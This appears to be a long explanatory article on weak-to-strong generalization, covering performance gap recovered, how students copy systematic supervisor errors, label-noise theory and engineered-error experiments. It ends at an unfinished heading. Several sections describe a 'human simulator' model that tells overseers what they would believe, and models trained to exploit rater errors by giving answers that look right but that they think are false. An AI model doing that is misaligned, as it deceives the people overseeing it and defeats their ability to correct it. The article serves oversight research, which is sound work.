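# Weak Supervisors Built to Make Systematic, Human-Like Errors

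## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on labels from a less capable supervisor, outperforms that supervisor. AI safety researchers study it because people increasingly have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare or grade a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, but training would still treat the rater's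 verdict as correct.

What a strong student model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels depends on what the student already knows and on what kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes. The first experiments mostly varied the sizes of the two models and did not control which mistakes the supervisor made. In a smaller body of work, experimenters build an engineered supervisor, whose mistakes they choose in advance, and check whether the student learns to make them too. Both kinds of work use the same basic experiment.

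### The three-step experiment

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one. Both were pretrained, meaning that they had already learned from a large body of text; fine-tuning is the further training that fits such a model to a particular task. For each task the team did the following:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it predict the answers to items it had not seen. These predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels, and the small model is the weak supervisor.
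2. They fine-tuned the large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.

They then scored all three against correct answers and worked out the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

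Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test items right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

PGR is easy to misread because it is a ratio. In one side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for two stronger vision models. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The second student was more accurate, but its PGR was only about 0.42, compared with about 0.58 for the first, because its ceiling was further above AlexNet's accuracy.

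PGR also doesn't show which of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied. In the earlier example, the supervisor got 60 of 100 answers right. If the task has only two possible answers, a student with 75 right might keep 57 of the supervisor's correct answers, fix 18 of its errors, copy the other 22 and add 3 mistakes of its own. Another student with 75 right might keep 51, fix 24, copy 16 and add 9. Both have a PGR of 0.5. Measuring inherited error therefore also requires measuring how often the student agrees with the supervisor on the items the supervisor got wrong.

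The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language benchmarks, covering topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Reward modelling had the weakest results of the three tasks and is the closest to how developers actually train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

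Students can outperform their supervisors even though training rewards them for matching the weak labels. Burns and colleagues attribute this to elicitation. A large pretrained model that can write complicated code presumably also has some ability to judge whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels only need to specify the task. But the student may instead learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited training data, simply fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

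### Random errors, systematic errors and the human simulator

Which outcome occurs depends partly on whether the supervisor's errors are random or systematic. A teacher marking spelling tests makes random errors if, when she is tired, she occasionally marks a wrong answer right or a right one wrong, and nothing about the word or the pupil predicts where. She makes a systematic error if she believes that "accommodate" has one m and marks the correct spelling wrong every time. A pupil can learn the systematic error because features of the item predict it.

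Alignment researchers fear that a capable model will output what its human supervisor would say instead of what it believes to be true, like a pupil who knows the right spelling but writes "accomodate" because that gets the mark. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, called this kind of model the human simulator.

Their example is an AI that runs a vault holding a diamond. People watch the vault through a camera and train part of the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Two ways of answering would do well in that training. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give identical answers as long as people can see what is going on. But if a thief tampers with the camera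 in a way no person could notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Mistakes in the training labels break the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator in favour of the simulator, which is the wrong outcome. If a human labeller is ever fooled, the simulator reproduces the wrong label and the translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside to ask what happens when the labels contain no mistakes, a case they already found worrying. Experiments with engineered supervisors start from labels that do contain mistakes.

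An error can follow from features of the item and still be hard for a particular student to learn, because the pattern is complicated or because the student doesn't represent the features involved. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this precise for linear learners scored by squared error. In two constructed cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 6 in one and 3 in the other. In the first case, the largest component of the supervisors' error lies in a direction the student can represent, so the student learns it. In the second, the student can't represent that direction, so training filters the component out. The numbers don't carry over to large language models, which are not linear learners, but the cases show that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much harm its labels do.

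### Why small-model errors may flatter the method

A small language model's mistakes depend on the item, so they are not random noise. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means the students copied some of the errors. Unexpectedly, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had trained on those errors and had more capacity to fit them. Agreement also declined with student size in chess and reward modelling.

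This result is encouraging for GPT-4 and a GPT-2-sized supervisor, but it is much less clear whether it is encouraging for people supervising superhuman systems. On a task with two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so part of the trend may be that larger models are more accurate. The other part, Burns and colleagues suggest, is that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Pretraining had not prepared the students to predict a much smaller network's errors.

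Pretraining prepares a model to predict people, because its data consists largely of what people have written, including their misconceptions. Burns and colleagues say future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, meaning ones that training can easily draw on, while their own student models may have had no such features for imitating a weak model. They call this mismatch "imitation saliency". Copying the supervisor may therefore have been easier to avoid in 2023 than it will be later, and the measured PGR may be too high. They leave open how different kinds of bias in the weak labels affect generalization, though they began to study this using artificial label errors.

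Models can predict human choices rather well when trained on human data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) states that Centaur matches human behaviour more closely than either the original Llama or existing cognitive models across a range of tasks, including some absent from its training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters can match a reproduction of Centaur on people held out of the training data, although larger models still do better on new kinds of task.

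*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It tested two of Google's Gemini models playing pupils. Both scored almost perfectly and missed the natural spread of real pupils' results. The more capable model was no more realistic; its scores bunched even more tightly. So a very capable model can still imitate human limits poorly when asked to. For oversight, though, Centaur looks like the closer comparison. A student trained on human labels sees thousands of examples of what people actually chose, rather than role-playing from an instruction, and its loss is lower when it predicts those choices. But Centaur can't show whether choices in psychology experiments are anything like the mistakes an expert would make in reviewing code.

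In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 12 pairs of small supervisors and larger students without engineering any errors. Before training each student, they measured how far its mistakes overlapped with its supervisor's beyond chance, then compared that overlap with the student's gain across 15 language tasks. Students gained less when the overlap was greater (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models). The drop suggests that much of the raw relationship comes from the accuracy gap, and Goel and colleagues say they have not shown causation. The direction still makes sense, since a supervisor can't correct blind spots it shares with the student. The paper also compares 130 models and finds that more capable ones make more similar mistakes.

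A model can predict a mistake without sharing it. For example, it may know that "accommodate" has two m's and also know which teachers think otherwise. Goel and colleagues measured how much models share mistakes, whereas imitation saliency concerns the ability to predict them, so a student could score well on their measure and still be an excellent human simulator.

Later work has continued to use a small model as the supervisor. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that nine AI agents at Anthropic had raised PGR on a chat-preference task to 0.97 in five days. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. One of the agents' methods (PGR 0.78) estimated how the supervisor's error rate varied from item to item and used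 those estimates to correct the labels. When the team tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the larger model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure particular to the data and models used. The 0.97 is a real advance on the benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't test what happens when the student can easily predict the supervisor's errors.

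### Anthropic's proposal for testbeds

In January 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team suggested a way to build a weak supervisor that makes systematic, human-like errors. The team's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* distinguishes noisy oversight, as when experts disagree about a hard problem, from systematically wrong oversight, and treats systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit as the hardest case. It uses R* for the true reward, which is based on whether answers are actually correct, and R for the proxy that training has to use, such as the verdicts of fallible human raters.

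The supervisor's error on each answer is R − R*, the reward it gives minus the true reward. Suppose each mark in the spelling test is worth 1. The teacher gives "accomodate" 1 when the true reward is 0, so R − R* is 1. For the correct spelling it is −1, and for most other words it is 0. A pupil who can work out this difference knows exactly which wrong answers earn marks. A model that can do the same, and is trained to maximize R, may learn to give answers that look right to its overseers but that it has reason to think are false.

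To study this, Anthropic proposed starting with a student model M and a task where R* is available, and then taking four steps:

1. Introduce systematic errors into R* on purpose, which gives R.
2. Make sure that M understands the errors, for instance by explaining some of them in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).
3. Train M against R, possibly with the help of an oversight technique, such as a debate between models or training only on cases where R is very likely correct.
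4. Evaluate M against R*.

The main experiments of 2023 lacked the second step, although Burns and colleagues did make the supervisor's errors easy to predict in a few side experiments. In the main experiments, a large student might have ignored its supervisor's errors because it had no good way to predict them. Here the experimenter describes the error pattern to the student in a system prompt, so a method that still leads the student to correct answers has passed a harder test. However, a sentence in a system prompt is a crude substitute for what a model learns about people in pretraining, and the student may use the two differently.

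Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, ran a small experiment close to this design. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model one-digit additions with a proposed answer and had it judge whether the answer was right. They designed the reward so that rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was. In one condition, the training prompts described that suggestibility accurately, and the test prompts described an evaluator who could not be swayed. These models judged the sums correctly 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% for models trained without the description and 48.4% for models trained with shuffled descriptions. The 73.8% average covers nine training runs, and the model learned to use the description in only six of them.

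In Harris and colleagues' experiment, the model already agreed with wrong sums before any training, and its accuracy was 52.6%. Training on the flawed reward without a description of the error left its accuracy about the same. The experiment therefore gives evidence that describing the error can help a model overcome it, but little evidence that the flawed reward taught the model anything false. Harris and colleagues also didn't train a model on the true reward, so there is no measured ceiling from which to calculate PGR.

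### What a sound experiment needs

The first requirement is a set of correct labels that are kept out of the student's training and used only for scoring. These can be hard to get. In the 2023 reward-modelling task, the labels used for scoring were themselves human preferences, so a student that avoided a common human error would have been marked wrong. Arithmetic, chess and multiple-choice science questions are less interesting tasks, but they are safer because their correct answers don't depend on human preferences.

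The experimenter also has to state the supervisor's error rule. Results with small language models as supervisors are hard to interpret because nobody can write down the rule by which they go wrong. If the rule is "every answer about fractions adds the denominators", the experimenter can test the student on fractions and on everything else to see whether it learned the rule or just got worse in general.

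An experiment should compare a student trained on labels with a built-in bias to the same student trained on labels with an equal share of errors scattered at random. Matching the error rates separates the effect of the pattern of errors from the effect of their number. The same student should also be trained on correct labels to show how well it could have done, since a score of 70% is good if it reaches 72% with correct labels but bad if it reaches 95%.

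Few studies have all five. Most of those that come closest build one of three kinds of bias into the supervisor: misconceptions it applies consistently, failures concentrated on hard or unfamiliar cases, or judgments that persuasion or presentation can sway.

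## Why a student copies regular errors and averages out random ones

A student trained on a supervisor's labels learns how often the supervisor gives each label to each kind of item. If a teacher marks a certain spelling wrong in 80% of the tests where it appears, the student that best fits her marks gives "wrong" a probability of 80%. If it must give a single answer, it picks "wrong" every time. With enough data, and enough capacity to tell the kinds of item apart, the student gives each kind the supervisor's most common label.

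On a task with two possible answers, the student therefore ends up right every time where the supervisor is wrong less than half the time, and wrong every time where the supervisor is wrong more than half the time. A student doesn't pick up a tired teacher's occasional slips, but does learn her belief that "accommodate" has one m, because she is wrong about that word in every test.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give a general form of this argument. They write η(x) for the probability that an item with features x truly belongs to class 1. The supervisor mislabels a true 0 with probability ρ₀(x) and a true 1 with probability ρ₁(x). The probability that such an item carries the label 1 is then

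η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ₁(x)) + (1 − η(x))ρ₀(x)

The best predictor of the supervisor's labels answers 1 when η̃(x) is at least one half, while the best predictor of the truth answers 1 when η(x) is at least one half. If the features determine the correct answer, η(x) is 0 or 1, and the two predictors agree as long as the supervisor's error rate is below one half. On ambiguous items, they can disagree even when the error rate is that low. Suppose 60% of one kind of item belong to class 1, and the supervisor mislabels 30% of those but labels every class 0 item correctly. Only 42% of the labels are then 1, so the student answers 0 for all of these items and is wrong on 60% of them, although the supervisor mislabelled only 18%.

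With more than two classes, the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, as the amount of data grows without limit, suitable networks can tolerate evenly spread random errors at any rate below (K − 1)/K for K classes (90% for ten classes).

The student must also output its most probable answer. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it repeats the supervisor's errors at about the same rate. *Transcendence* (2024) considers a single expert who sometimes answers at random and is otherwise correct. It proves that a model trained on this expert outperforms the expert at a low enough sampling temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers.

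Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with many supervisors in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, and gave each expert a fixed set of true and false beliefs. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. Each expert's errors were regular, but they averaged out because the experts held different false beliefs. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, and in that case adding more raters doesn't help. It can help if people write mostly about subjects they know, since this may make the right answer the most common one in the data even if most people would get it wrong.

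### A supervisor that is wrong one time in five

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of the items in a two-choice task, and a student trained on correct labels would score 100%. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are correct for every kind of item, so the student's accuracy approaches 100% and PGR approaches 1.

Now suppose a fifth of the items are fraction problems, and the supervisor gets all of them wrong and everything else right. The student learns to get fractions wrong too. It scores 80%, the same as the supervisor, so PGR is 0.

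In a mixed case, three quarters of the errors are systematic. Fraction problems make up 15% of the items, and their labels are again all wrong. The remaining errors are spread at random over the other problems and affect 5% of all items. The student copies the systematic errors and averages out the random ones, so it scores 85%, and PGR is (85 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 0.25.

The general rule follows in one line. Let e be the supervisor's error rate and s the share of its errors that the student copies, so that the student's error rate is se. Then

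PGR = [(1 − se) − (1 − e)] / [1 − (1 − e)] = (e − se)/e = 1 − s

PGR is 1 minus the share of errors copied. This holds only if the ceiling is perfect and the student makes no errors of its own. If the ceiling model has an error rate c, and the student gets a fraction n of all items wrong that the supervisor got right, the formula becomes

PGR = [e(1 − s) − n] / (e − c)

In the earlier example with a 60% supervisor and a 90% ceiling, the two students copied 55% and 40% of the supervisor's errors, so the simple rule would give PGRs of 0.45 and 0.60. Both students actually had a PGR of 0.5, because the second added more mistakes of its own.

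Systematic errors can also make a student worse than its supervisor. Suppose all the wrong labels fall on a recognizable third of the items, where the supervisor is wrong 60% of the time. Its overall error rate is still 20%, but the student gets that whole third wrong because most of the labels there are wrong. It scores about 67%, for a PGR of about −0.67. If the same number of errors falls on half the items, at a rate of 40%, most labels in that half are correct and the student scores 100%.

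That threshold applies to tasks where the student picks a class. When labels are scores and training minimizes squared error, the student learns the average score for each kind of item. Random overrating and underrating still cancel out. But if a rater gives confident-sounding answers an extra point one time in five, the average score for those answers rises by 0.2, and the student learns that increase, though a bias this small would have disappeared in a two-way choice.

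### The dispute over label noise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system that perfectly learns and maximizes their ratings will exploit those errors, with fatal results. In *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a fictional dialogue posted on LessWrong, an optimist responds by citing experiments in which neural networks learned well from extremely noisy labels. The optimist asks why biased ratings wouldn't just reduce performance slightly, if the same holds for future AI.

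The experiments in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) used deliberately corrupted labels and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels for images of a given digit, about 11 were correct and about 10 pointed to each wrong digit, which left the correct answer slightly ahead.

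Rolnick and colleagues also biased the noise toward particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one.

Critics in the forum discussion replied that these results support Yudkowsky. They read the published chart as showing about 50% accuracy when the right digit and the most common wrong digit were equally common labels, which is what a network would score by guessing between the two. They expected accuracy to fall toward zero once the wrong digit became more common than the right one. Yudkowsky is concerned with cases where people usually give the wrong answer, and the experiment had none.

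Defenders of the optimist's point answered that mislabelling a digit often, though less than half the time, is itself a regular and describable error, and that it had done the networks little harm. They also cited the finding by Burns and colleagues that larger students agree less with their supervisors' mistakes. They took this as evidence that predictable rater errors don't obviously lead to disaster, though they accepted that such errors can do some harm.

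One critic tried to estimate from Burns and colleagues' charts how much copying had lowered the student's accuracy. In the critic's rough figures, the supervisor was right on 60% of items, and the student agreed with it on 90% of those and 70% of the rest. The student would then be wrong on 34% of all items, and 28 of those 34 points would be cases where it agreed with a wrong label. Another participant objected that this overcounts copying, because some items are hard for both models and the student might have missed them even after training on correct labels. The objection is sound, and it also applies to s in the formula above. Separating copied errors from shared difficulty requires knowing which items the ceiling model gets wrong.

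The critics have the better case on the digit experiment. Its noise depended only on which digit an image showed, and the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one. It therefore can't show what a network does when its raters are usually wrong about a recognizable kind of image. The defenders are right that the one-half threshold makes a good deal of human bias harmless in classification, but how much human error lies above that threshold is an empirical question that the digit experiment doesn't address.

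Test accuracy also doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about maximizing. A digit classifier is tested on images that someone else supplies, but a model trained by reinforcement learning produces its own answers and moves toward whatever raters overrate. An error that affects 1% of ordinary answers could therefore affect most of the answers the model ends up giving. One participant recalled Christiano's 2015 example of a system that predicts how people label videos. If a video showed only text offering people $100 to label it an apple, the system might label it an apple. Random test videos would almost never include that one, but a search for videos that score highly as apples might well find it.

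The defenders also pointed out that on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, accuracy fell as noise rose, even though the correct label remained the most common one. Under the most-probable-label argument, accuracy should not fall at all, so these networks were not at the limit it describes.

### What keeps students away from the limit

Accuracy on ImageNet most likely dropped because there was too little data for that much noise. Random errors cancel only over many examples. Rolnick and colleagues found that a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A student with too little data for the level of noise can do badly even when no feature of the items predicts the errors.

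More data doesn't always help if the student is too rigid. In a simulation, Cannings and colleagues drew 90% of items from one class and 10% from the other, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, came close to the lowest achievable error rate of 7% as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses each class's average position and share of the labels to draw a straight boundary, stayed well above that rate even with large samples. The flipped labels had changed those averages and shares, and the method couldn't correct for the changes.

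Stopping training early can help a student avoid systematic errors, since it may learn the broad task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small two-layer network trained on a linear network's labels in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, using artificial data that mixed easy signals, hard signals and noise. When data was plentiful, the student corrected its supervisor's labels early in training but could get worse if trained too long. When data was scarce, the student memorized noise, and whether this did any harm depended on how much data it had.

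Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They measure error by KL divergence, which compares two models' predicted probabilities. They show that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. The student can therefore improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but training on weak labels tends to reduce that disagreement.

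The bound doesn't guarantee that disagreement helps, because a student can also disagree with correct labels. A developer needs some trusted labels to choose a good stopping point. One participant in the forum discussion expected that careful early stopping could usually prevent larger students from getting worse under a fixed supervisor, but their performance would eventually plateau because training would have to stop so soon.

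Regularization, which penalizes large or complicated changes to the model, similarly helps when fitting the supervisor's errors takes a bigger change than learning the task. If the errors follow a simpler rule than the correct answers do, the penalty pushes the student toward the errors.

Whether it takes a bigger change for a pretrained student to answer correctly or to copy the teacher's errors depends largely on the features it already has. Suppose the student represents "this sum is correct" clearly and "this teacher adds the denominators" only faintly. A short round of fine-tuning will mostly strengthen the first feature, and the student may answer fraction problems correctly even though every fraction label is wrong. If it represents both clearly, it can fit the teacher's labels exactly by using the second feature for fractions and the first for everything else. This is why Burns and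 colleagues worry about imitation saliency.

According to the summary of recent theory in *Trust Functions* (2026), students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data lets them correct those mistakes. For example, a student can correct a mislabelled item that sits among correctly labelled ones the student treats as similar, because it gives them all the same answer. An error that covers a whole region leaves no correct neighbours to learn from. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) presents related theory on labels and data biased toward certain groups.

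### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Labels alone don't show which of them are wrong. If a supervisor applies one rule to every fraction problem, the labels look equally consistent whether the rule is right or wrong, and only outside information can show which it is.

Some theorems supply that information as an assumption. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers errors whose probability varies from item to item but not with the correct label. If that probability stays below one half, any method that becomes optimal at predicting the noisy labels also becomes optimal at predicting the true ones. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) find that, in general, no method can guarantee an excess error below a constant multiple of the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy labels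 is impossible without some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

A strong student also has information from pretraining. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether that is enough. They assume that a pretrained model is a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas, and that the desired model contains the same concepts in different proportions. For example, a base model might answer sometimes in a helpful persona and sometimes in an unhelpful one, while the desired model uses only the helpful one. The weak supervisor has the right proportions, but its answers within each concept are biased.

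Under these assumptions, fitting a student to the weak labels does not converge on the desired model, however many labels there are. Mixing in data from the base model doesn't fix this. Somerstep and colleagues prove a lower bound on the squared error that combines the supervisor's bias with the base model's and doesn't shrink with more data. They also study label refinement, in which the strong model sees weakly labelled examples and writes new labels. This can greatly reduce the bias, but some generally remains because the strong model still gives some weight to the wrong concepts.

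Somerstep and colleagues then construct a procedure that does converge. It estimates the separate concepts from the base model's data, estimates their proportions from the weak labels, matches the two sets of concepts and combines them. The result takes its content from the strong model and only the proportions from the supervisor. The matching works if each concept in the supervisor's answers resembles its true counterpart more than it resembles any other concept. A supervisor biased enough to make one concept look like another would make the matching fail. They call the procedure idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

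They tested a simplified version on a toy task. Four small language models supplied the weak labels, and GPT-4o-mini had to learn a desired persona without losing accuracy. Ordinary training on the weak labels made it less accurate. Refinement kept its accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely, while the matching procedure transferred the persona and kept accuracy. The test didn't use a chosen error rule, and separating two personas is much easier than separating a true belief from a common misconception.

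The negative result is also narrower than it may sound. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the weak labels are biased within each concept, so it isn't surprising that a student fitted to them ends up biased. A student with a permanent error can still be far better than its supervisor, with a PGR well above 0. The more useful finding is that the weak labels and the base model can together contain enough information to recover the right answer, even when standard training on the labels fails to find it.

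### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

If some bias is unavoidable, it matters which biases a given student will pick up. For a linear student that keeps only the part of the labels it can represent, Li and Cai give an exact rule for the squared error:

student error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

Here A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. The student's gain over the supervisor is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, minus A. If the student can represent the truth completely, A is 0, and the gain is exactly the part of the weak labels that the student failed to fit. Yao and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an error measure based on KL divergence, where the student beats the supervisor by at least the remaining disagreement between the two models. Their proof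 also needs an assumption about the models' confidence.

The student can't tell from the weak labels how much it has gained, as one of Li and Cai's examples shows. Let u, z and v be three independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. Now compare two possible truths:

- If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor was right about v and the student has thrown away something correct. The supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25.
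- If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor had v backwards and the student has thrown away an error. The supervisor's squared error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25.

Training on the weak labels does harm in the first case and good in the second. Because the inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both, a researcher cannot tell the cases apart with any amount of unlabelled data.

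A modest number of correct labels can help a developer choose among supervisors. Li and Cai study how to weight several supervisors when training one student. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights shrinks at least as fast as (m − 1)/n, up to a factor for label noise. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features in the student's representation. Comparing five supervisors therefore takes far fewer correct labels than training a large student from scratch, but even the best combination may be poor if all five share an error.

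Picking the most accurate supervisor is a weaker strategy when errors are structured. In a simulated set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai chose the error structure for the simulation and leave open how often real supervisors' errors are structured this way. The exact rule also applies only to linear students.

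Within those limits, the rule is a reason to prefer supervisors whose mistakes the student cannot represent. A small model with idiosyncratic errors might be a better teacher than a more accurate person whose errors are common in the student's pretraining data.

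## Same error rate, different pattern of errors

If students copy systematic errors and average out random ones, two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this in three experiments in an appendix to their 2023 paper, holding the share of wrong labels fixed and changing which labels were wrong. This appears to be the earliest direct test of the idea in weak-to-strong research.

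Matching the error rates makes PGR easier to interpret, because the supervisor's score and the ceiling stay the same when only the pattern of errors changes. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 90%, each extra percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR, whichever labels the student trained on.

Burns and colleagues conjectured that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one that is much better at predicting the supervisor's labels will generalize worse after plain fine-tuning. Their main experiments may have made imitating the supervisor unusually hard, so they built cases in which it was easy.

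### A supervisor the student can simulate exactly

The first experiment used linear classifiers. Burns and colleagues ran SciQ, a set of science exam questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the model's internal representation of each item, a list of numbers called features. Each weak supervisor was a classifier that could use only the first k features, while the strong student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features.

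The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labelled items and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. Students trained on these labels barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying errors. Agreement was below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and light regularization. Li and Cai's rule for linear students likewise predicts that, under squared error, a student gains nothing over its supervisor if it can represent everything in the supervisor's labels.

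For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random to make label sets with the same accuracies as before. Students trained on these sets were far more accurate than their labels. Both conditions had the same number of wrong labels, but the student could predict the errors only in the first.

They also tried mixing the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, which means it removed the added noise and kept the supervisor's own errors.

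In the earlier example of mixed errors, PGR was 0.25 even though the student copied every systematic error. A real supervisor's errors are also partly random, so a decent PGR doesn't show that a student has avoided learning its supervisor's bias.

The student is at a disadvantage here because it is a linear classifier. Pretraining may make the correct answer easier for a large language model to learn than the supervisor's mistakes, but little in this setup does that for the linear classifier.

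### Six ways to choose the wrong labels

The second experiment returned to fine-tuned language models. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues measured how often a small supervisor was wrong. They then started from correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match that error rate, choosing which ones to flip by a rule. With the small model's own labels included, this gave six sets:

- **Weak supervisor:** the labels that the small model actually produced.
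- **Random:** wrong labels on randomly chosen items.
- **Longest prompt:** wrong labels on the items with the most characters.
- **Shortest prompt:** wrong labels on the items with the fewest characters.
- **Ceiling model unconfident:** wrong labels on the items where the strong model trained on correct labels was least sure.
- **Ceiling model confidently correct:** wrong labels on the items where that model was right and most sure.

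PGR varied greatly between rules, although every set contained the same share of wrong labels. Burns and colleagues plotted the results for three datasets but did not give values for individual rules. They said that it is trivial to choose errors that generalize well, and gave random noise as an example.

Over two passes through the training data, they tracked how often the student agreed with correct labels and how often it agreed with wrong ones. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at the task first and began copying errors later. With the longest-prompt rule, students started copying much sooner. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout, because they learned the task without learning which labels were wrong. The confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards a student for trusting its own predictions, reduced the late copying of the weak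 model's errors.

Because of these differences, a developer who chose an early-stopping point by experimenting with small-model supervisors might stop training too late for a supervisor whose errors are easier to learn.

The length rules produce extreme systematic errors. If the matched accuracy is 75%, the longest-prompt rule mislabels every item in the quarter with the longest prompts and labels the rest correctly. Real biases are usually partial. A rater might mislabel 40% of long answers, which is below the one-half threshold. None of the six rules was built to test this kind of bias.

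The length rules are not much like human error either. A tired person may make more mistakes on long items, but will not reliably give the opposite of the right answer, since that would require knowing the right answer. Someone with a misconception gives the answer the false belief implies, which is sometimes correct by luck. The results with length rules show that a student can quickly learn a regular error unrelated to the subject matter, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would learn a plausible false belief as quickly.

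The two rules based on the ceiling model's confidence are harder to interpret. The ceiling model probably gets many of its least confident items wrong. On those items, the flipped label matches the answer the student might have given after training on correct labels, so the student may agree with some of the errors because the items are hard for both models. The confidently-correct rule reverses the clearest examples of the task. It is a useful adversarial test, but few human raters would get all the obvious cases wrong and all the difficult ones right.

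### Writing the supervisor's label into the prompt

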